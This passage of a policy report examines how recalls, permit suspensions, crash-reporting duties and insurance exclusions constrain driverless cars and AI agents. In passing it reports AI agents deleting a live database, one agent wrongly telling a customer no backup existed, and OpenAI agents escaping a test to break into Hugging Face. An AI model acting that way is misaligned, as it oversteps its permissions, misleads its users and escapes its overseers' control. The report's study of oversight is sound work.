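Changing tools doesn't help lawyers much either. Vaquill found that, of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in specialist legal research tools. A lawyer who switches from ChatGPT to one of these after reading about Mata may reasonably expect fewer errors, but may also stop checking for them.

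Lawyers may eventually delegate the checking to AI as well. Liu and colleagues built an AI agent that looks up citations in legal databases, and tested it on excerpts with planted errors. With GPT-5, it found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It did worst on wrong page references, catching only about half. The Fifth Circuit's abandoned certificate would have required a human to do the check. But under Rule 11, the lawyer who signs is responsible for the result, so a lawyer with a sufficiently reliable checker could leave both the drafting and most of the checking to AI.

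## Do recalls and permit suspensions hold back driverless cars for long?

Regulators have more power over driverless cars than judges have over lawyers' use of AI, because they can order the cars off the road. Permit suspensions have stopped individual companies for months or longer, while recalls have mostly let the cars keep driving. Neither has stopped the industry from growing, and the United States now has about four times as many robotaxis (self-driving taxis) as in late 2023.

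A recall requires a manufacturer to fix a safety defect. In the United States, the manufacturer reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Most recalls are formally voluntary, though some follow years of investigation. For an automated driving system, the fix is usually a software update, which the company can install while the cars stay in service. An update counts as a tighter limit only if it restricts the car, for example by keeping it off freeways.

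A permit suspension takes away a company's right to operate. States issue these permits, and the company has to satisfy the state to get its permit back.

| Company | Trigger | Measure | Duration | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Test car killed a pedestrian, March 2018 | Uber halted all road tests; Arizona suspended its permission to test | Nine months, then limited tests elsewhere | Uber sold the unit in December 2020 |
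| Cruise | Car dragged an injured pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspended its driverless permits; Cruise halted driverless service nationwide | Driverless service never resumed | General Motors ended funding in December 2024 |
| Tesla | Crashes with Autopilot in use | Recall of about 2 million cars, December 2023 | No interruption | NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024 |
| Waymo | Cars entered closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Recalls, two freeway pauses and a ban from California freeways | First pause at least 37 days; ban in force in late November 2026 | Service on other roads continued |

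### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and relied on a safety driver to step in, but the driver was looking at her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, so nobody else was watching the road.

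Uber stopped all its road tests, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car and drove only a short route, in daylight and good weather, at no more than 25 miles per hour. This was a real tightening because the cars did less and had more people supervising them.

The death set Uber back, but the company kept its driverless-car unit for another 33 months. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the later sale of the unit as evidence that poor safety leads to commercial failure, but Uber sold it in a year when the pandemic had wiped out much of its ride business and the company was shedding other expensive projects. Uber has since returned to driverless cars as a booking service, and customers in Austin and Atlanta have been able to get a Waymo through its app since 2025.

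Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits after a crash that a human driver started. On 2 October 2023, that driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had tried to play the whole video but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. The employees knew about the dragging and did not mention it aloud.

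On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV's response to an earlier crash suggests it might have been more lenient with a more candid company. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that August, the DMV asked Cruise only to halve its fleet during the investigation. The October injury was much worse, so the DMV might have suspended the permits anyway, but the suspension would probably have been shorter if Cruise had described the dragging at the first meeting.

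Cruise closed after GM ended its funding in December 2024, not as a direct result of the crash or the concealment. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then Cruise was driving in several cities again with people at the wheel, so a return to driverless service was still possible. After the crash, the chief executive had resigned, the company had laid off about a quarter of its staff, and it had admitted to federal prosecutors that it filed a false report. Its fines from federal and California authorities came to about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise.

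Cost was therefore the immediate reason Cruise closed, and the failure to disclose probably contributed more to that decision than the crash did. Cruise had no paying passengers for over a year while Waymo attracted more of them, which made it harder for GM to justify further investment. A company with steady profits might have survived the same scandal.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA widened the inquiry to whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed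 to the recall.

The update made warnings larger and added checks when a driver turned on Autosteer, the steering function, away from the highways it was designed for. It also locked drivers out of Autosteer for a week if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The lockout is a tightening because drivers cannot override it. But drivers can learn to ignore the larger warnings, just as users of coding agents learn to approve prompts without reading them. Drivers could also still use Autosteer on roads it was not designed for.

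Four months later NHTSA closed its original investigation, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. After identifying 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Part of the remedy also fails the test of enforceability because, as NHTSA noted, owners had to opt in to it and drivers could easily reverse it.

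Twenty crashes do not prove that the update failed, because two million cars cover a great distance in four months. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven on Autopilot before and after it. The agency asked Tesla for extensive data. In late 2025, two years after one of the largest recalls of driving software, the inquiry was still open and NHTSA had not said whether the update had made drivers more attentive.

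### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. It owns its cars, so it can update all of them without waiting for customers to agree. Its recalls since the start of 2025 include these:

| Filed | Fault | Cars | Response before the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | 1,212 | Fix installed by December 2024 |
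| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Fix installed by mid-November |
| May 2026 | Could enter flooded roads | About 3,800 | Operational changes from 20 April |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway driving paused from 19 May |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Update on 6 November |
| November 2026 | Misjudged manual traffic control | 4,488 | Fix installed by 6 November |

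In the first two cases, the recall itself did not change how the cars operated. Waymo's filing on gates and chains, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 16 collisions, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had finished updating its cars more than four months before the filing, and said it issued the recall to meet regulatory reporting obligations. The filing was useful as a public record, but it did not restrict the cars.

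The school-bus fault shows that a car can become less safe after it enters service. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had long included a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, new software changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting behind a school bus could then treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations before Waymo finished installing the fix.

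Waymo's fix may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. If so, changes made after the official remedy may have solved the problem.

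Waymo was stricter about freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it made some changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better and slowed down when it detected one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help cars that had entered construction zones, which restored a little human supervision.

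Waymo began a gradual return to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the May restriction. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return in late July. Waymo had replaced a firm limit, staying off freeways, with software that it expected to make freeways safe. About three months later, cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November.

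Early in November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November, the day before Waymo's latest update, but Wilkins, drawing on the recall filing, places it a few days after the update. If Wilkins is right, the update failed within days. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

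The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers both the deployment and the testing permit. It will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. In June, by contrast, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return.

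The ban is narrow. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the total number of areas as 13, while Potter gives it as 15. Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas, although California's order does not apply in other states. Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere, and so did freeway tests with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo filed its two latest recalls on 19 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

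### One company stops while others grow

Waymo's fleet grew steadily throughout this period. Its recall filings give a rough count, since most of them cover nearly every driverless car the company owns. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covered 444 cars with software from before 20 December 2023. Recalls covered 3,067 cars in November 2025 and 4,488 a year later, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) for the later figure.

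Waymo added about 120 cars a month both before November 2025 and in the following year, the year of the school-bus, flood and freeway recalls. Growth slowed only in percentage terms. The count is approximate because the filings define their populations slightly differently. It also doesn't measure any business lost to the freeway pauses, because it includes cars that cannot use freeways.

Other companies have grown too. NHTSA estimates in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) that Tesla had about 1,000 robotaxis in October 2026, but doesn't specify how many ran without an employee on board. Waymo and Tesla together have about 5,500 cars. In late 2023, Waymo and Cruise together had about 1,400, counting Waymo's 444 and the 950 that Cruise recalled after its crash.

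Two suspensions support the claim that regulators restrict one company while the industry expands. Arizona suspended Uber's tests in March 2018, and Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix that December, at first with safety drivers. California suspended Cruise in October 2023 and let Waymo expand its paid service to Los Angeles the following March. States have a good reason to treat companies separately, since punishing Waymo for Cruise's conduct would weaken Waymo's incentive to be safer than its rivals.

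The industry has grown, but suspensions may still have slowed it. If Cruise had survived with 950 cars and all else had stayed the same, there would now be about 6,400 robotaxis, so its closure would have reduced the total by 15%. If Cruise had instead grown tenfold, as Waymo did, there would be about 15,000, and the reduction would be 63%. Both scenarios assume that Waymo and Tesla would have grown just as fast against a strong rival. If Waymo took over the passengers Cruise would have carried, the effect on the industry could be close to zero.

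Some of the growth may also be warranted. CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* cites Waymo's own estimate that, over 170.7 million driverless miles to December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is roughly right, putting more Waymos on city streets is not over-delegation, even though they sometimes break the law around school buses. The estimate mostly concerns surface streets, so it doesn't help much in judging whether the cars were ready for freeways.

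### Have the surviving companies become more careful?

Suspensions might restrain companies that are never suspended. Waymo's executives saw Cruise lose its permits and then its funding, and may have become quicker to restrict their own cars. In that case, counting cars would miss most of the effect.

Waymo's filings offer some support. The company released software that largely fixed its cars' collisions with gates and chains 23 months after the first listed collision, in December 2022. It began installing a fix for school buses 44 days after the first known event. In May 2026 it restricted freeway driving one day after its cars entered the Bay Area construction zone. It also extended November's pause to states where nobody had ordered one.

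There are other explanations for this speed. Driving at high speed past construction workers is more dangerous than bumping into a gate, and by May Waymo already knew about the problem from Phoenix. Waymo was also less cautious when caution would have disrupted its service more. In late 2025, Austin's school district asked it to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined and relied on its software fix.

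Researchers could get better evidence by comparing companies' practices before and after October 2023. They could measure how long each company tests with safety drivers in a new city before removing them, how many cars each remote assistant looks after, and how often a company restricts its cars before a regulator asks. If Cruise's suspension made other companies more cautious, these practices should have changed soon afterward, and most of all in California, where the DMV can impose the same penalty on them. The number of repeat faults per million miles would show whether this caution made the cars safer.

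### Newer permit rules

State rules have become stricter in some respects. Texas, one of the largest markets for driverless cars, used to require no special permit. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed the state's authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. They get it largely by certifying that they meet the requirements, so the main change is that the state can now suspend a company's authorisation if its vehicles endanger the public.

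In California, a law in force since July 2026 lets police send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Before that, police couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. The DMV can also restrict only the activity that went wrong, as it did with its freeway order. A regulator may be more willing to impose a limit like this than to shut down a whole service, though the company loses less from it. In 2025, however, the DMV proposed opening the state's roads to driverless heavy trucks, which it had previously excluded.

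Federal policy has moved towards faster deployment. The federal government issues no operating permits for driverless cars, but its safety standards assume that a car has controls for a human driver. A manufacturer that wants to leave these out can apply for an exemption, and NHTSA may attach conditions to it. In June 2025 NHTSA promised to decide such applications in months instead of years. The agency kept its crash-reporting order but relaxed some of the requirements.

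Tesla has shown that a company can start service without waiting for an exemption. On 3 September 2026 it put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. American law lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Tesla had certified that the Cybercabs met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine whether Tesla had reached that conclusion by deciding that some of the standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Passengers could still ride in the cars during the audit.

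## Do reporting duties turn single accidents into standing rules?

Regulators cannot order a recall or suspend a permit over a fault they don't know about, so many governments require companies to report accidents. Together, these reports can reveal faults that no single accident would. Reports about American cars have led to several investigations, but these can run for years without producing a limit. Reporting duties for AI models are newer, and there is no public evidence so far that a report has led to a limit.

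The process starts when a company learns of an accident, decides that it meets the legal threshold and files a report. The regulator compares the report with others and looks for a common cause. If it finds one, it can press for a recall, restrict the product or write a rule for the whole industry.

The process that turns an accident report into a standing rule can fail at every stage. The company may lack the data to tell whether its system was running. The accident may fall below the reporting threshold, or the report may arrive months late or omit the detail that links it to other accidents. The regulator may lack the staff or the legal power to act. Even when every stage works, the result is usually a fix to one company's product, which leaves other companies free to make the same mistake.

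### The American crash-reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless systems or driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's older rules required only quarterly reports, did not identify cars with automated systems, and covered a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect.

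NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the requirements from 16 June 2025:

| Crash | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar | One day if involved | Five days if struck |
| Airbag deployed | Five days | Five days |
| Car towed away, driverless system | Five days | Five days |
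| Car towed away, driver assistance | Five days | No report unless another trigger applies |
| Other driverless crashes | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

A company that reports late or not at all can be fined up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The longer deadline probably did little harm. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. The narrower thresholds matter more. If a Tesla on Autopilot hits a barrier and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla no longer has to report the crash. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the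 cars had become safer.

The order has at least remained in force. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation in early 2025 that the new administration would repeal it. In 2026 NHTSA kept the order unchanged after receiving 14 comments, most of which supported an extension. The order now covers 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. The agency estimates that reporting takes companies 39% fewer hours than it did under the previous version.

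### From four crashes to an investigation

A Tesla case shows how the process works and how slow it can be. In November 2023, a Tesla was in a fatal crash while using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that still needs an attentive driver. Tesla reported the crash seven months later. In October 2024, with four reports of FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.4 million cars.

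NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, seven of them from reports under the order. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD had not detected that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or had warned the driver only just before impact. Most of the nine crashes hurt nobody, and each alone might have looked like a driver's lapse, but together they pointed to a weakness in how FSD detects its own loss of visibility.

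In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. In July it was still gathering evidence, almost 32 months after the fatal crash. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerned an internal document about radar, which Tesla had stopped using in favour of cameras alone. NHTSA was also examining why Tesla in 2024 had changed FSD's poor-visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

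Tesla started developing an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. This is the best sign in the case that a report affected a company's conduct, but Tesla may have prepared the report and started the update because it had learned what happened. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. A better warning also doesn't reduce what FSD may do unless the system won't operate when its cameras cannot see.

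The seven-month delay was part of a wider problem. NHTSA began an audit in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had filed some reports "several months or more" after crashes. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. NHTSA later concluded that limits in Tesla's data could have led the company to under-report crashes in poor visibility. A regulator can compare only the crashes it knows about, so the pattern may include more than nine cases.

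Reports filed under the order also contributed to an investigation, covering 2.9 million Teslas, into traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) also lists drivers' complaints and media coverage as sources, so the agency might have acted without the order, though perhaps later.

### Newer duties for AI

The European Union, California and New York have created similar duties for AI. The EU has one for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education or the courts, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models.

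| Duty | Main triggers | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | National authority | Set by member states | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, most powerful models | The same harms | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
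| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; loss of control that injures or kills; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |

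The EU's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed them, and the new date depends on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The figures for its fines come from Braidwood (2026), who heads the AI compliance company GLACIS. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

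### Would anyone have to report a deleted database?

Reporting duties probably don't turn single accidents into standing rules. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, nobody was injured and the loss was far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's law, SB 53, also applies to developers of the most advanced models, so Anthropic could have a duty to report an incident but a customer or a hosting company such as Railway could not.

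SB 53 covers some deception that causes no injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Replit's agent wrongly told a customer that no backup existed, which falls far short of that standard.

The EU's rules are less clear. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so the reporting duty for high-risk systems would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent. The maker of a powerful general-purpose model might still have to report a deletion if it caused "serious harm to property". But it is uncertain whether lost data would qualify, and a company that recovered everything, as PocketOS did, would have a weak case for claiming serious harm.

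A driverless taxi crash that does $1,001 of damage to a parked car must appear in a monthly report, while California's threshold for catastrophic property damage from AI is about a million times higher. A high threshold spares companies paperwork, but it also keeps a regulator from seeing minor cases that could show a serious one is likely. Replit's and PocketOS's agents both damaged live data while doing test work, and a regulator with both reports could have asked other companies whether their agents could do the same.

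### Proposals for better reports

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, would qualify immediately, even if nobody had yet been harmed. They compare this to the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Regulators would also assess incidents with a common cause together, as EU financial rules require for computer failures at banks. Near misses could trigger an alert if they revealed a weakness that other systems or countries might share.

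The researchers tried their criteria on ten incidents, some real and some based on structured scenarios. Five qualified for international escalation and two for an alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged ricin plot. One alert concerned a platform for AI agents that had exposed its database, which did little damage but could have done much more. Because the designers applied their own criteria, the exercise is better evidence of where the criteria give awkward answers than of how often regulators would apply them correctly.

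Reports also need enough detail for an investigator to recognise a common cause. New York requires a report to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A statement that an agent had deleted a database could meet this requirement without explaining how it happened. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the businesses that use agents to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. At PocketOS, investigators could use those records to determine whether the main problem was the agent's reasoning, the overly broad token or the missing delay on deletions, each of which would call for a different limit.

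### Forecasts and incidents

The AI laws mostly followed forecasts of risk. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before agents were in wide use. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES justifies mandatory reporting on the grounds that voluntary disclosure is inconsistent, and names no incident. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stronger rules, and observe that once-hypothetical risks have become documented concerns. This is evidence against the claim that caution influences law only after harm, although these laws mainly require disclosure and seldom restrict what a model may do.

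In 2026 an incident influenced California policy through publicity, without a mandatory report. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

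No public evidence from 2026 links a report filed under SB 53 or the EU AI Act to a new limit on an AI system. Such a link could exist without being public, because California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and its first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's reporting duty starts on the same day.

### Reputation and candour

Some people hope that disclosure will change companies' behaviour even if regulators do nothing, because customers and investors avoid products with bad records. For that to happen, the public must know whose product failed and why. NHTSA publishes crash reports with the company's name, but companies may ask it to withhold the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and parts of the description. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports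 that Tesla redacted the reasons its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. NHTSA can still read what Tesla redacted, so redaction hampers the public more than the regulator.

California's system is even less likely to affect developers' reputations. CalMatters reporter Khari Johnson (2025) points out that the annual summary will be anonymous, so the public will not learn which models were involved.

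Publicity also gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public report costs a company $5 million in lost business. If the company hides the incident and gets caught, it loses the same $5 million and pays a $1 million fine. Hiding is cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 83%. If the fine were $139 million, NHTSA's maximum, reporting would be cheaper even if the chance of getting caught were only 3.5%.

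Confidentiality can have a similar effect without a larger fine. If a confidential report costs the company only $500,000, and a hidden incident becomes public when the regulator discovers it, the $1 million fine is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 8%. California's secrecy may therefore produce more honest reports while weakening public pressure. This tradeoff is reasonable only if the state acts on the reports, since nobody else will have the information to do so.

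Aviation investigators reduce the conflict by examining accidents and near misses without assigning blame, a precedent that Gomez and colleagues cite. A regulator can do this and still punish concealment. California's DMV could punish Cruise severely by suspending its permits. AI developers need no comparable permit to release a model, so under SB 53 the main legal penalty for hiding an incident is a fine that a large developer could easily afford.

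## Do insurers make companies limit what AI may do?

Many businesses could not pay for a serious accident without insurance, so insurers could push them to restrict their AI systems without any new law. By late 2026, however, insurers had put most of their effort into securing the right not to cover AI losses. A few specialist policies require companies to test their systems, but there is no public case of an insurer making a company reduce an agent's autonomy.

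### Three ways to respond to a risk

An insurer worried about AI can exclude AI losses from a policy, charge more to cover them, or require safeguards as a condition of cover. Requiring safeguards gives a company a direct reason to supervise its systems better. A higher premium does too, but only if companies that supervise their systems well pay less than others of the same size.

In a hypothetical example, an unsupervised agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. Supervision costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.2%, so the average yearly loss falls from $50,000 to $10,000. If the insurer lowers the yearly premium by $40,000 in return, the company saves $20,000 a year.

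Under an exclusion, the company bears the whole loss, so supervision still reduces its losses by an average of $40,000 a year. But in 99 years out of 100, a company that skips supervision saves $20,000 and nothing goes wrong. A company worth only $1 million also has less to lose, so supervision reduces its losses by an average of only $8,000 a year, which is less than the $20,000 cost.

The company also has to know about the exclusion. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), Erin Kenneally warns that many companies have lost cover for AI without realising it. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, so she benefits from this concern.

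An exclusion gives a stronger incentive when it applies only to careless companies. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early policies against computer losses. All three excluded losses caused by a failure to back up files or take reasonable steps to maintain security, so a company could keep its cover by making backups. An AI insurer could similarly cover the loss of a deleted database unless the agent had been able to delete it without approval.

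### The new exclusions are much broader

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms that most American insurers use for general liability policies, which pay when a business harms someone else. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that one of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code.

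*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition covers both systems that return text and then wait, and agents that plan and act. A company therefore can't regain cover under this form by restricting its agent or switching to a closely supervised chatbot.

In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an even broader "absolute" exclusion for insurance policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the exclusion as extending to a company's own policies and procedures for AI. A company would therefore not regain cover by supervising its AI well.

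More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It also cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were using them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. Insurers have a reason to hesitate, since a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive to customers who use AI every day.

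Insurers' fear of future losses seems to have prompted the ISO forms. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for a way to deal with an "emerging risk". Lyons explains that they have little loss history and worry that one faulty system could produce thousands of identical claims. They also had existing lawsuits to consider. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found a 978% increase in AI-related suits between 2021 and 2025, though most AI litigation has concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, not the actions of agents.

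The exclusions are therefore a precaution taken before harm occurred, at least for AI agents. They protect the insurers' money but do not directly limit any AI system.

CSIS calls this "regulating by withdrawal" and argues that, for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. If so, exclusions would strongly limit how companies use AI, but there is little sign of this yet. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites IBM's annual study of data breaches, in which the share of organisations that require IT department approval before anyone deploys an AI tool fell from 45% to 38% in a year. It may be too early to see an effect, because a new exclusion applies to most companies only when they renew their policies.

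### What policies for AI agents require

Some insurers sell cover of up to about $50 million for AI failures. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Armilla, which launched its cover in 2025, requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality. CSIS reports that Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures, and that Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover.

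The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), another specialist insurer, maintains a standard for agents called AIUC-1. To get certified, a system must reach set scores in tests that outsiders run every quarter. The standard also requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether an answer has support and citations that users can see, both meant to guard against hallucinations. ISO 42001, a rival standard from the International Organization for Standardization, requires testing but sets no pass mark. This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for AIUC, a conflict they disclose. Other co-authors work for the insurer QBE and the broker Aon.

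Most of these requirements concern how well a system performs, not what it is allowed to do. An agent could give accurate, well-supported answers and still have permission to delete a live database. But Trout and colleagues suggest insurers ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, and how often people override it. They also want minimum standards for restricting an agent's access to tools and data. Such restrictions could have kept the PocketOS agent away from an account-wide token.

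Another rule they mention would let an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, see private data, and either communicate externally or make major internal changes. Under this rule, an agent that reads incoming email and can see customer records could not send messages by itself. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes charging more for systems with more agency, unless they have safety mechanisms.

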